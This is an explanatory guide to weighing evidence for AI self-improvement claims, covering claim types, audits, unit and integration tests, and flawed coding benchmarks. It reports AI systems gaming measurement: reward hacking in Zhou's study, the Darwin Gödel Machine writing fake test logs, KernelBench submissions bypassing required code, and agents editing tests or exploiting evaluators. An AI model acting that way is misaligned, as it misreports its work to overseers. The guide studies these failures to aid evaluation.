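# How to judge evidence for AI self-improvement: component tests and end-to-end results

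## Self-improvement claims and the three kinds of evidence behind them

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system keeps the improvements it makes to itself, and those improvements help it make more. I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than any person at all such work could design even better machines. Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003) a theoretical program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

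Current systems try a change, measure the result, and keep the change if the result is good, without requiring a proof that it helps. A claim that such a system improves itself is therefore only as good as the measurements behind it, and these vary widely. The label "self-improvement" hides these differences. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, mapped 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found the label used for models that revise a draft answer, models that train on their own output, agents that edit their own code, and systems that carry out AI research. Nearly all of that work improves a system against a fixed outside standard. Systems that also rewrite their own standard of success, with no person reviewing the result, are rare.

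### One cycle, step by step

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, taking in information and acting until the job is finished. For example, a small agent might read suppliers' invoices and fill in a table with the supplier, the amount and the due date. Its instructions are in a one-page text file, which it may rewrite at the end of each day.

The cycle starts when the model reviews the day's corrected mistakes, most of which confuse the invoice date with the due date, and proposes new instructions with a rule about dates. A script then tests the draft by running the agent under the new instructions on 40 practice invoices with known answers and counting how many it gets entirely right. If the draft scores higher than the current version, the script selects it, and it replaces the old file so that the change is still there the next morning. In the next cycle, the changed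 agent works through new invoices under the new rule, makes new mistakes, and drafts the next revision from them.

Without the overwriting, the agent has corrected itself only temporarily. If another system does all the revising, the agent may get better, but it is not improving itself.

Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Env*, recorded a real sequence of this kind. They gave a language model with 27 billion parameters a bare set of tools and up to ten rounds of three hours each, and asked it to improve its use of factual knowledge, without naming a test to aim for. The system first rewrote some of its surrounding code. The revised system then wrote 48 training examples and trained the model on them. On 500 short factual questions, accuracy rose from 82% to 85% after the first change and to 88% after the second. On a set of hard science questions, it fell from 65.2% to 53.0%. The revised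 system did make a further improvement on short factual questions, but this was a single run, and the loss on science questions was about twice the total gain on factual ones.

### Model, harness and improver

That run changed both the model and its harness. The model is the trained neural network, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The harness is the code around the model that manages its prompts, tools, memory and search. Changing the weights takes training data and a lot of hardware, and nobody can read the result line by line. Changing the harness means editing text or code, which a person can inspect and undo. The invoice agent changes only its harness. Agents that are free to choose also seem to favor harness changes. Of the twelve runs in which Qu and colleagues named no benchmark, only two ended with a change to the model's weights.

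A separate line runs between the part of the system that solves tasks and the improver, the part that proposes changes. In the invoice agent, the instruction file belongs to the task-solving part. The prompt that tells the model how to turn a list of mistakes into a new draft belongs to the improver, even though the same model does both jobs. What decides the matter is use, as Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, argue for robots: software that predicts how objects will move is part of the task-solver when the robot plans a grasp with it, and part of the improver when it generates practice material for training. In slightly simplified notation, their account comes to two equations:

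xₜ₊₁ = U(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

φₜ₊₁ = R(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

Here x is the task-solving part, φ is the improver, and D is the experience the system gathers in round t. The first equation describes ordinary learning, in which the current improver turns experience into a new task-solver. The second describes a revision of the improver itself. The revised improver then replaces the old one in the first equation for the next round.

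Researchers disagree about whether a process without the second equation counts as recursive self-improvement. Han and colleagues require a revised improver, as do Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, who illustrate the levels with a coding agent. An instruction to run tests before submitting a patch changes how the agent works, and a new rule for choosing training examples changes how it learns. They call the process recursive only when the agent revises the procedure that produces such rules and then uses the revised procedure. The wider definition also allows a fixed improver, provided that earlier gains help later ones. For example, an agent that has learned to read invoices more accurately may also read its own error reports more accurately. Good's argument depends on a revised improver, which only the narrow definition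 requires. Because the wider definition includes the many useful loops whose improver never changes, anyone who uses it has to specify which kind of loop they mean.

### Tests, benchmarks and audits

Discussions of this evidence often use two terms from software engineering, "unit test" and "integration test". A unit test runs one small piece of code on a fixed input and compares the output with the expected answer. For example, it might check that a date function turns "3 March 2026" into the format that a table requires. An integration test runs several pieces together and looks for faults in how they interact. It might check whether, after a rewrite, the next cycle loads the new instruction file or keeps using an old copy. Lecture slides by Anderson, Pezzè and Young add a further level, the system test, in which the tester ignores the code's structure and checks the whole program against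 its requirements. This level is needed because a program can pass every unit and integration test and still not do what its owner wanted.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems or versions of one system. Qu and colleagues used four: 198 science questions, 30 problems from a mathematics competition, 89 command-line tasks, and the 500 factual questions. A score is less informative when the benchmark is small. One of their runs raised the mathematics score from 53.3% to 56.7%, which is one more problem solved out of 30, averaged over three attempts.

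The other two terms describe how a score is used. A development signal is the score or test result that the process uses to choose which changes to keep. An audit is a measurement of the claimed improvement that played no part in choosing changes. For the invoice agent, the count on the 40 practice invoices is the development signal, and an audit might use 200 other invoices that the owner withholds until the end. The same benchmark can be used for either purpose, but it can't audit a version it has already helped to select.

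A little arithmetic explains the rule. Suppose the invoice agent gets 60% of invoices right and ten rewrites don't change its accuracy. Its scores on 40 invoices will still vary around 24 correct, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 3.1. If the ten scores vary independently, the best will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, or nearly 29 correct. The script keeps that version and the log shows a rise from 60% to about 72%, but the agent still gets only 60% of new invoices right.

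A development signal can mislead by chance, but it can also mislead because of a consistent error in the scoring, which more cycles make worse. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small language models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them for answers that the model itself judged to be correct. Zhou then audited the answers by checking for exact matches with the true answers, which the judge never saw. In the main experiment, training raised the share of answers that passed the judge from 72% to 94%, while audited accuracy stayed near 20%. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving what its designers wanted it to measure. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's step-by-step reasoning. In a test that allowed such reasoning, the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy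 was only about 9 percentage points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how often the model is wrong to begin with. The inflation disappeared when Zhou rewarded exact matches instead of the judge's verdict, which points to the reward signal as the cause.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Suppose now that the maker of the invoice agent announces that it improves itself, and an outside observer asks for evidence.

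The maker may point to code that exists, such as a function that rewrites the instruction file. An observer who reads the code can confirm that the agent has a way it could change itself. A careful reader can also work out what the agent is unable to change, for example whether it could edit the practice invoices or the scoring script. The observer cannot learn from the code whether the function has ever run, or whether anything got better when it did. Even a record of completed revisions adds little. In the study by Qu and colleagues, the controlling software accepted any update that loaded and ran, and the researchers warned the agents in their instructions that such checks establish "executability, not capability improvement". In one run, an outside improver, the model GPT-5.6 Sol, made ten accepted changes to the harness. The final system scored lower than the original on all four benchmarks,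 falling from 53.3% to 36.7% on the mathematics problems.

A second kind of evidence comes from tests of part of the behaviour. The maker gives the model five mistakes about due dates, and the model drafts a sensible rule. With that rule, the agent reads 19 of 20 due dates correctly, up from 12. This shows that the rewriting step can produce a useful change under conditions the maker chose. It doesn't show whether the new rule makes the agent worse at reading amounts, whether the selection script would have picked this draft over a worse one, or whether a tenth rewrite would help as the first did.

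Tests of this sort can be demanding and still leave the main question unanswered. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) let coding agents rewrite the skills of a simulated household robot for 123 rounds. Each proposed change had to fix a recorded failure and then hold up in trials comparing the old and new versions on fresh scenes. Changes kept passing, but the robot never completed the target task, putting condiments on the top shelf of a fridge. Some of the vision models that the agents found and installed for the task were never used. Wang presents this as one long experiment without controls, so it does not show how common such an outcome is.

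Code and partial tests together make up component evidence, which shows that one part of a self-improvement process exists or works when tested alone. Component evidence is easy to collect and helps locate the fault when a process fails. It can also refute a claim without further measurement. For example, if no code carries the revised instructions into the next cycle, the agent is not improving itself recursively.

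End-to-end evidence comes from running the whole process and measuring what it is said to improve. The maker lets the invoice agent run for twenty cycles and saves the version after every fifth. The maker then scores the original and the four saved versions on the 200 locked-away invoices, giving each the same time and money. If the scores are 60%, 66%, 71%, 73% and 73%, the observer may conclude that in this run the process as a whole produced a real gain, most of it in the first ten cycles. The step from 71% to 73% means little, because chance alone moves a score on 200 invoices by about three points either way.

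How much more the observer may conclude depends on the design. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, set four conditions for their own experiment:

- several successive improvements within one run, because a single favourable rewrite could be luck;
- a fixed budget for evaluating every version;
- gains that hold on tasks outside the selection process;
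- a comparison with a strong agent that people had developed.

The invented run does reasonably well on the first three but lacks the fourth, so a competent clerk might also have reached 73% with an hour of editing. The run also doesn't show whether a second run would give a similar result, or whether the agent has become better at rewriting instructions or just has better instructions now. These are separate claims, and each needs its own test. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes five such claims.

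### What rests on the difference

Companies and regulators rely on such claims to make large decisions, such as whether a model may work on its own successor. To decide that, they need to know how far capability could rise before a person next checks it. A demonstration that the model can edit training code does not show this, but it may still justify precautions, because end-to-end evidence is available only after the process has run.

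The problem is worse for forecasts of accelerating progress, which depend on how much one round's gain adds to the next round's. Tests of a single part can't measure that. A forecaster who uses a measured coding speed-up as the strength of the whole feedback loop is assuming that the gain in one part carries over to the whole, which is the point in dispute.

Investors sometimes need less evidence. A sound audit of the current version is enough for someone who buys the invoice agent for what it does today. But someone who pays extra because the agent will supposedly keep improving is paying for the improvement process, and should ask for measurements over repeated cycles and more than one run. Such measurements are scarce. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that 22% of 90 studies that call their own systems recursively self-improving had audited two or more complete reruns. The scarcity may be worse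 at the leading AI companies, where the stakes are highest, because outsiders can observe self-improvement work there only through what the companies choose to publish, as Chen, Wang and Qu point out.

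## Stating exactly what is claimed

No measurement can confirm or refute the claim "our AI improves itself", because it leaves open what got better, by how much, and who did the work. Anyone judging the claim first has to work out which kind of improvement the speaker means, then fill in those details so that a measurement could contradict it.

### Five claims under one label

Chen, Zhu and Zheng separate five claims that papers on self-improvement make. One is a product claim, about how well the final system performs, and the other four are process claims, about how the improvement process behaves. The invoice agent can illustrate all five if it is also allowed to rewrite its improver, the prompt that turns a list of mistakes into new instructions.

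| Claim | What it asserts | Version for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system beats the initial one under the same evaluation budget | After twenty cycles, the agent reads more invoices correctly than on the first day |
| Accumulation | Performance rises across the rounds of a run | Accuracy is higher after ten cycles than after five, and higher again after fifteen |
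| Repeatability | The process produces gains again when it restarts from the same point | Five fresh copies of the original agent also improve over twenty cycles |
| Better improver | Given identical starting systems and equal resources, a later improver's revisions work better than an earlier one's | Starting from the original instruction file, the latest drafting prompt writes a better revision than the first one did |
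| Compounding | The gains from better improvers themselves grow | Each new drafting prompt beats the one before it by a wider margin |

Proving a later claim in this order does not prove all the earlier ones. If the agent's first rewrite raises its accuracy from 60% to 73% and the other nineteen change nothing, the product is better, but gains have not accumulated. If accuracy climbs steadily in one run, but four reruns from the same start end where they began, the gains accumulated once and did not repeat. Gains can also repeat without building from round to round, as when every run ends near 70% after rising and falling along the way.

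A run can produce a better improver without raising accuracy. If the agent adopts a harmful rule about amounts on the second day and never drops it, accuracy may stay at 60% to the end even if the drafting prompt has improved. An observer could detect the improvement only by giving the old and new prompts the same original instruction file and comparing what they produce.

The opposite mistake, crediting the improver with gains that came from elsewhere, is easier to make. Chen, Zhu and Zheng imagine a system in two states, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver adds 0.1 when it starts from A and 0.8 when it starts from B. If an early improver starts from A and a later one starts from B, the later one appears better by 0.7, although the two are equally good. For the invoice agent, A might be a version that can barely read the invoices, and B a version that reads most of them correctly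 but needs one small fix because it writes its answers in a format the scoring script rejects.

Compounding requires a better improver, but a better improver may not lead to compounding, since an agent may make one useful revision to its drafting prompt and never manage another. A fixed improver can make the first three claims true. Of the 90 studies in the census that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, 36 claim at most a better product, 28 claim at most accumulating gains, and 26 claim a better improver. A reader therefore can't tell from the label alone which claim to test.

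### The blanks in the sentence

Someone who knows which claim is at stake still has seven blanks to fill:

- what changed;
- whether the changed part belongs to the system that made the change;
- what persists afterwards;
- on which tasks the improvement holds;
- against which comparison;
- at what cost;
- what people did.

For the invoice agent, a complete product claim might read: "Over twenty daily cycles, the agent rewrote its own instruction file and kept each accepted version. On 200 new invoices from the same suppliers, it got 73% entirely right with the rewritten file and 60% with the original, under the same time limit. The run cost $40 in model use, and a clerk corrected the agent's mistakes every day." The clerk's corrections matter because without them the agent would have had no list of mistakes to learn from.

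The change may be in the model's weights, its memory, the harness, the training data, the improver or the evaluator. A change to the evaluator must be mentioned separately, because scores from before and after it are not on the same scale.

Whether the changed part belongs to the system depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Salvaggio (2026) raises this problem in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* by asking what the "self" is. A coding agent that edits its own tools is improving itself. If it trains a separate model that it never uses, it is doing AI development, which may be valuable but isn't self-improvement. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that the changed part belonged to the system running the process in 52 of the 90 studies, was a component that the system went on to use in 25, and was a separate target in 13. If the boundary included a whole company and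 its staff, almost any technical progress would count as self-improvement.

Only four of the studies made changes that ended with the task, so persistence is rarely the problem in this literature. Comparison and resource use cause more trouble. An improved agent may beat its original version but lose to it when the original gets extra attempts for the same money. A claim should also state how resource use is measured, because two systems that try the same number of changes can use very different amounts of computing.

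Announcements most often leave out what people did. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) gives these details for the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edited its own code over 80 rounds. People supplied the first agent and its tools, the benchmarks, the sandbox, and the rule for choosing which versions to build on. The agents read logs of their own test results, proposed changes and wrote the code for them. They did not change the outer search procedure, which people had also written. In another project, Wang's household robot needed about two human repairs to its harness for every skill change that the process accepted.

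### What companies and researchers mean by the term

Companies differ mainly over that last blank. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, some count any AI feedback on improving a model as self-improvement, while others require AI to do the work fully autonomously. In the same article, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, takes a view close to the first. He argues that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, because people use each generation of models to write code for the next.

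Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." Fortune (2026) uses a slightly looser definition that allows "little human intervention". Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, apply the term to systems that contribute to their own improvement. They also report that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

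Differences in definition can look like disagreements about the facts. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems". That is compatible with Anthropic's "not there yet" if OpenAI is using a wider definition.

Researchers mostly disagree about whether self-improvement requires the improver itself to change, and Li and colleagues favor the wider definition. A claim has to specify both whether the improver changes and how autonomous the process is, because these are separate questions. For example, a script can run unattended all night without altering its improver. Engineers who use each new model to build better research tools are revising the improver, but people are involved at every step.

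A single article can shift between meanings of recursive self-improvement. The Financial Express' *Anthropic warns AI on the brink of building itself* first defines it as a loop that runs without significant human intervention. It later says this is "already entering practical application" because models write code and run optimization software, which treats evidence that models assist people as evidence that they work autonomously.

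Reporters also fill in blanks that the speaker left. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that the company had "begun to see glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". Al-Sibai's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Is Now Seeing Signs of Advanced AI Improving Itself* pointed out that he gave no specifics, so all seven blanks are empty. Live Science's *Meta AI takes first step to superintelligence* reported that the systems were improving "without human input", a phrase that does not appear in the lines it quoted.

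Something similar happened with A-Evolve-Training, a system that tried out training techniques on a 30-billion-parameter model over four rounds. Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that its developers do not interpret their result as evidence of recursive self-improvement, but Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* presents the system as a limited form of it.

### Claims that are wider than their tests

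A claim can be clear and still go beyond what the experiment tested. Chen, Zhu and Zheng use the term "scope gap" for cases where a paper's title, abstract or introduction presents a broader domain, or a higher level of self-improvement, than the experiments test. They recorded one in 27 of the 90 studies, or 30%. People checked a random sample that included 22 of the 90, and the share among those was 55%. Most of the codes behind the 30% figure came from an AI-assisted reading that no person checked study by study, and the sample indicates that this reading missed many gaps. The true share is probably well above 30%, though 22 studies are too few to estimate it precisely.

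The count includes statements of motivation, so neither figure measures how often papers overclaim. According to the abstract of a paper on a system called MetaRSI, self-improvement must eventually work in sciences where argument, replication or measurement settles what is correct. The paper's experiments use coding and science problems with definite answers. This difference counts as a gap, although the sentence in the abstract describes an ambition.

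The gap is plainer in *HELIX* (Fan and Huang, 2026), subtitled "Model–Harness Co-evolution for Recursive Self-Improvement". The paper proposes three stages: build harnesses for a fixed model, train the model on records of the resulting runs, and rebuild the harnesses to suit the new model. The experiments carry out only the first stage and prepare data for the second. Fan and Huang combined modules from four existing harnesses and tested 65 of the combinations on 100 programming tasks, with one attempt per task. The best combination solved 52 tasks, while an existing harness with the same model solved 50. With 65 combinations tested, a two-task lead for the best one could easily be luck, although two of the combinations also stayed slightly ahead when each task got ten attempts (about 55% success against 53%).

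Fan and Huang then turned 200 runs from a further test into 438 training records, but they state in their limitations section that the paper "does not train an updated model". Because the model never changed, the experiments did not show co-evolution. A more accurate title would describe a method for comparing harnesses and collecting training data from them.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontis-MA1*, reported a larger gain but claimed less for it. They trained a language model to write and revise machine-learning programs, using the scores those programs earned when run. On a set of machine-learning competitions, the model's average medal rate rose from 39% to 61%, with the same harness and twelve hours per task before and after training. This supports a product claim. They say recursive self-improvement requires a sustained loop in which each upgraded system further improves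 the process that produces its successors. They write that their system does not yet achieve this, and their title accordingly says "towards". The search procedure around the model stays largely fixed, and the model improves programs that solve outside tasks, not language models.

### Two headlines rewritten

Futurism's *Creation Myth* appeared in February 2026 under the headline "OpenAI's Latest AI Was Created Using 'Itself,' Company Claims". The AI was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI described as "instrumental in creating itself". Some parts of this claim are easy to specify. A model changed, and the change persisted because OpenAI released the new version. Early versions of the model helped to debug its training and manage its deployment.

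People did a great deal of the rest. OpenAI's announcement, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) quotes, traces the recent gains to "research projects spanning months or years across all of OpenAI", which Codex was accelerating. The comparison is the real difficulty. OpenAI reported good benchmark results and a 25% gain in speed over the previous model, and these support a product claim. The headline is about how OpenAI made the model, so the relevant comparison is the same project without the model's help. A testable version would read:

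*OpenAI staff used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug its training and manage its deployment, and finished the model N days sooner than they would have without it.*

Someone would have to supply N and explain how they estimated it. Even then, the sentence would describe only faster development. To claim that the new model is a better improver, OpenAI would have to show that it speeds up development more than its predecessor did.

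The other headline is the title of Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The milestone, which OpenAI announced in September 2026, was an "automated research intern". Fortune gives the company's definition: "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". OpenAI judged by its own metrics that it had reached this goal. Rewritten, the headline becomes:

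*By OpenAI's own metrics, one of its models can complete well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities and assess the results.*

An outsider with access to the model could test this by giving it a set of such tasks and counting the successes. But the sentence contains none of the five claims, because it describes an ability and doesn't mention any system that improved through its own changes. "On the road to self-improving AI" adds a forecast about where the ability will lead. OpenAI's next goal, a system that can set its own research questions, has a target date of March 2028. To claim self-improvement instead of forecasting it, the company would have to show that the intern's work went into a later model and made it better than it would otherwise have been.

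## Checking that the code runs and what its tests cover

Once a claim is specific enough to test, the quickest check is whether its software exists, runs and does what its makers describe. Reading the code and tests may take a day, while auditing repeated cycles can take weeks. A fault in the code can make that audit pointless.

### Four questions about the code

An observer can ask four questions about any part that is supposed to produce an improvement, such as the function that rewrites the invoice agent's instructions:

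1. Does the code exist?
2. Can the running program reach it?
3. Did it run in the reported experiment?
4. Did its output change what the system did later?

A "no" at any point makes the remaining questions unnecessary.

The observer can confirm that the code exists by looking for it in the version that produced the reported results. The code's version history records the date of each change. If the experiment ran in May and the rewriting function first appears in July, the function can't have contributed to the result. Some conferences award a badge for publicly available code, but it shows only that there is code to inspect.

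To check whether the program can reach the function, the observer starts at the entry point, which is the command or file that launches the program, and follows the calls from there. The observer also checks the default settings, because the rewriting function may be behind a switch that is off unless the user turns it on. A program can produce a correct result without calling the code that was meant to produce it. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes this in submissions to KernelBench, a benchmark that asks language models to write fast programs for graphics processors. Some models wrote a real program of the required kind but never called it, and got the answer from a simpler implementation or an existing library.

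Logs can show whether the function ran. Over twenty days, the invoice agent should leave twenty entries, each with the time, the code version, the list of mistakes, the new draft and the scores. The observer should also look for errors that the program caught and ignored, since a function can start and fail every evening, leaving the old instructions in place. The surrounding software should write these logs, because a model can produce text that only looks like a log, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it wrote fake records of tests it had not run.

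Answering the last question usually takes an experiment. The observer repeats the run with the part removed, keeping the starting version, the inputs and the budget the same. If the agent does clearly worse without the rewriting function, the function mattered. If nothing changes, the observer has no evidence that the function contributed, but it may have produced something useful that a later part of the system ignored.

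Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, found this problem in a simulated investment agent. The agent estimates the state of the market, generates possible future returns, and then chooses a portfolio. Replacing its poor market estimates with perfect ones produced no detectable gain. The estimates could still have been a weakness, because the generator reproduced only 29% of the true difference in average returns between rising markets and crises, so even perfect information was mostly lost at that step. Alzahrani records such a result as "unresolved" instead of treating it as proof that the replaced part was good enough.

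### What a passing unit test establishes

A passing unit test is evidence only about the input its author chose. Readers have to infer whether the code also works on other inputs and with the rest of the program, and how safe that inference is depends on how the author built the tests.

Tests of AI systems often replace the model with a stand-in, a few lines of code that return a fixed reply. This is sensible because real calls to a model cost money and give varying answers. But if the stand-in always returns a well-formed rule about due dates, the test shows only that the program can handle such a rule. The real model may return an apology instead of a rule, or a rule that is wrong. Similarly, if a stand-in for the evaluator always reports that the new draft won, the test can confirm that the program adopts a winning draft, but not that the real evaluator can identify one.

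Tests are also less reliable when the same agent writes both the tests and the code. Suppose a supplier in London writes "03/04/2026" for 3 April, and the agent reads it as March 4. Its code will convert the date wrongly, and its test will pass because it checks for the same wrong date. Expected answers should come from another source, such as invoices that a clerk has already processed. The observer should also check the version history for changes to the tests, since an agent that can edit a failing test can make it pass without fixing the code.

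Developers often report coverage, the percentage of the program's lines that run during the tests. Low coverage shows that much of the code is untested, but high coverage is much weaker evidence that the code is well tested, because a test can run every line of a function without checking the result. Coverage also doesn't account for missing code, since it counts only lines that were written.

A better way to examine a set of tests is to break the code on purpose, which programmers call mutation testing. The developer makes one small change at a time, such as deleting the line that saves the new instructions or reversing the comparison between two scores, and runs all the tests after each change. If the tests still pass, they would also miss the same fault made by accident. If they detect 41 of 50 such changes, the developer knows to look at the nine they missed.

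The developer should also test the scoring script separately by giving it a submission that does nothing. An agent that returns an empty table should get no invoices right, and an unchanged instruction file should not count as an improvement. This test takes a few minutes and can reveal a serious fault before any search begins. According to the Scaling Intelligence Lab, some programs that did no computation passed KernelBench's correctness check because the checker read their output from reused memory.

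### Forty passing tests and a lost improvement

Suppose the invoice agent comes with 40 unit tests. Fifteen check how it reads dates and amounts, twelve check the drafting step with a stand-in for the model, eight check the selection script, and five check that the program can save and load an instruction file. All 40 pass, and together they run every line of the program.

The program has one setting for where it saves the instruction file and another for where it loads it from. The tests set both to the same temporary folder for convenience. By default the two folders are different, so the agent saves each accepted draft in one and, the next morning, loads the original instructions from the other.

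Each evening's results look normal at first. The selection script passes the draft straight to the agent, so the practice scores reflect the new rule. The draft gets 29 practice invoices right, the current version gets 24, and the log records an accepted improvement. After twenty days the log contains twenty accepted improvements, but the agent still reads 60% of new invoices correctly. The "current version" scores about 24 every evening, which is a sign of the fault because it should have started from the previous evening's winner.

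Breaking the code on purpose might not have exposed this fault, because each function works by itself and has a test that would detect damage to it. An integration test has to run two cycles in sequence:

```python
MARK = "rule-7391"

def test_next_cycle_uses_saved_instructions(tmp_path):
    agent = install_with_default_settings(tmp_path)

    day1 = run_cycle_in_new_process(
        agent, draft="Copy the due date. " + MARK, accept=True)
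    day2 = run_cycle_in_new_process(
        agent, draft="", accept=False)

    assert MARK not in day1.text_sent_with_invoice
    assert MARK in day2.text_sent_with_invoice
```

A stand-in for the model supplies a draft containing a mark that could not appear by chance. It also records the text that the agent sends with each day's invoice. A stand-in for the selection script accepts the draft. The mark should be absent from the recorded text on the first day and present on the second.

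The test installs the agent with its default settings because the fault is in those settings. It starts a new process for each day so that the program can't pass by keeping the draft in memory overnight. It also checks what the model received, because a correct file on disk proves little if the agent never reads it. The test's final line fails on the faulty version and passes once the developer has made both settings point to the same folder.

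Because the test needs no real model, it can run after every change to the code. This is especially useful for an agent that edits its own program, since the agent could complete eleven good cycles and then break the link between saving and loading in the twelfth. The test does not show whether the new rule helps. Chen and colleagues give the same warning about retained changes in general.

### Tests and human reviewers

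Test pass rates also overstate how much of an AI system's code is ready to use. Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the project's code, and writes a change. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the model does not see. The first set failed until the project's own developers fixed the problem, and the second passed both before and after their fix. The model's change should pass both sets.

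METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) followed up a smaller 2025 comparison, in which the research organization's own staff reviewed one model's test-passing code for 18 tasks much larger than those in SWE-bench Verified. For the follow-up, METR recruited four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 changes by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, and decided whether they would accept (merge) each one into the project.

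Reviewers also disagree with one another, so METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' scores averaged about 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the automated tests.

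Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which matters less to someone who only wants working software. Others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem. The models had one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer, as human contributors normally can, and METR does not conclude that they are incapable of mergeable work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the exact gap is out of date. METR also found weak evidence that maintainer acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but this result depended on which models METR included.

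Tests can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on a benchmark it had helped to create. Its engineers audited 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found that 59.4% of these problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. One problem's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name missing from the description, so correct solutions that used another name failed. Another problem's tests checked for fixes to three bugs, although its description covered only one.

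The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which its model found difficult. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. If a model could not solve any of those 82 fairly, it could score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

OpenAI also found that models from three companies had been trained on some of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the task description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning drew on later release notes that mentioned it. A rising score could therefore reflect memory as well as skill. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise*, estimated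 that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

The coding company Cognition tried to measure directly whether code is good enough to merge. According to its *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and defined what they would accept. The grading combines unit tests with written criteria. In version 1.1 of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a submission earns points for each criterion it meets but gets zero if it fails any that the maintainers consider essential.

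Cognition reports that FrontierCode's grading has an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro's, where a false positive is an unacceptable change that passes. The company also found that even the most capable models at launch struggled to meet the new standard. For version 1.1, Cognition published both a points score and a pass rate, so anyone quoting a FrontierCode result should specify which one it is. Even a mergeable change may contribute nothing to self-improvement, which is one reason the share of a company's code that AI writes is weak evidence of self-improvement.

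### Accepted skills and an unfinished task

The tests for Wang's household robot were fairly demanding. In 123 rounds, the robot never completed its target task, a sequence of about fifteen steps to move mustard and mayonnaise to the top shelf of a fridge. The coding agents could rewrite skills, such as finding or grasping an object, and install outside models for the skills to use. Only people could change the tests, the evaluators and the agents' memory.

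A new skill had to fix a recorded failure, work in fresh scenes, and go through trials on a separate task that the agents never saw. This process produced a real capability early on. The condiments started outside the robot's view, but the evaluator misreported the cause of the failure, so the agents wasted several rounds improving the robot's object recognition. After people corrected the evaluator, the agents requested a model for choosing viewpoints, found a bug in it, and built a skill for looking around the room. By round 16, the robot searched for objects it could not see.

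Finding the top shelf was harder. The robot's vision models could identify shelves but could not determine which one was on top, so the agents wrote geometric rules to find it. The skill grew to about three thousand lines with 33 adjustable thresholds. In round 36 a version passed every test and worked well for a while, but the problem returned when the robot began to view the fridge from other positions. The agents had only two recorded failures of this kind. In all 27 attempts, their changes fixed the same one and left the other unfixed.

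Some of the tests were weaker than they looked. A new skill did not have to beat the old one on fresh scenes if the old one already did well there, and the system accepted about two dozen changes based on recorded failures that the agents had already studied. When the system repeated trials in which the old and new versions had given different results, nearly half of the differences disappeared. The evaluator for reaching counted an object as reachable if it lay within a certain distance of the robot's arm, but the agents' skill ended up parking the robot almost exactly at that distance, where the arm could not grasp the object.

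Late in the run, the agents installed models that could interpret phrases such as "the top shelf". Each new model had to answer a sample question and leave existing functions intact before the system registered it. The robot called none of the eleven models first registered in the final rounds. The first ones for the shelf problem had passed their checks, but they were in a category that the relevant skill never consulted, so the running program could not reach them.

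A new grasping skill from round 118 beat the old one in repeated trials on unseen scenes, including the separate task, and the system adopted it. The next five rounds still produced no success, because the robot rarely got far enough to use the skill. In three of the four fridge scenes, the robot never found the shelf.

The robot sometimes succeeded at a simpler task, putting an object in the sink. Most of these successes were accidents in which the gripper opened in the wrong place and the object happened to fall in. A test of the final outcome alone would have counted them as progress. Wang recommends counting a new model as a capability only once a working skill calls it when it is needed.

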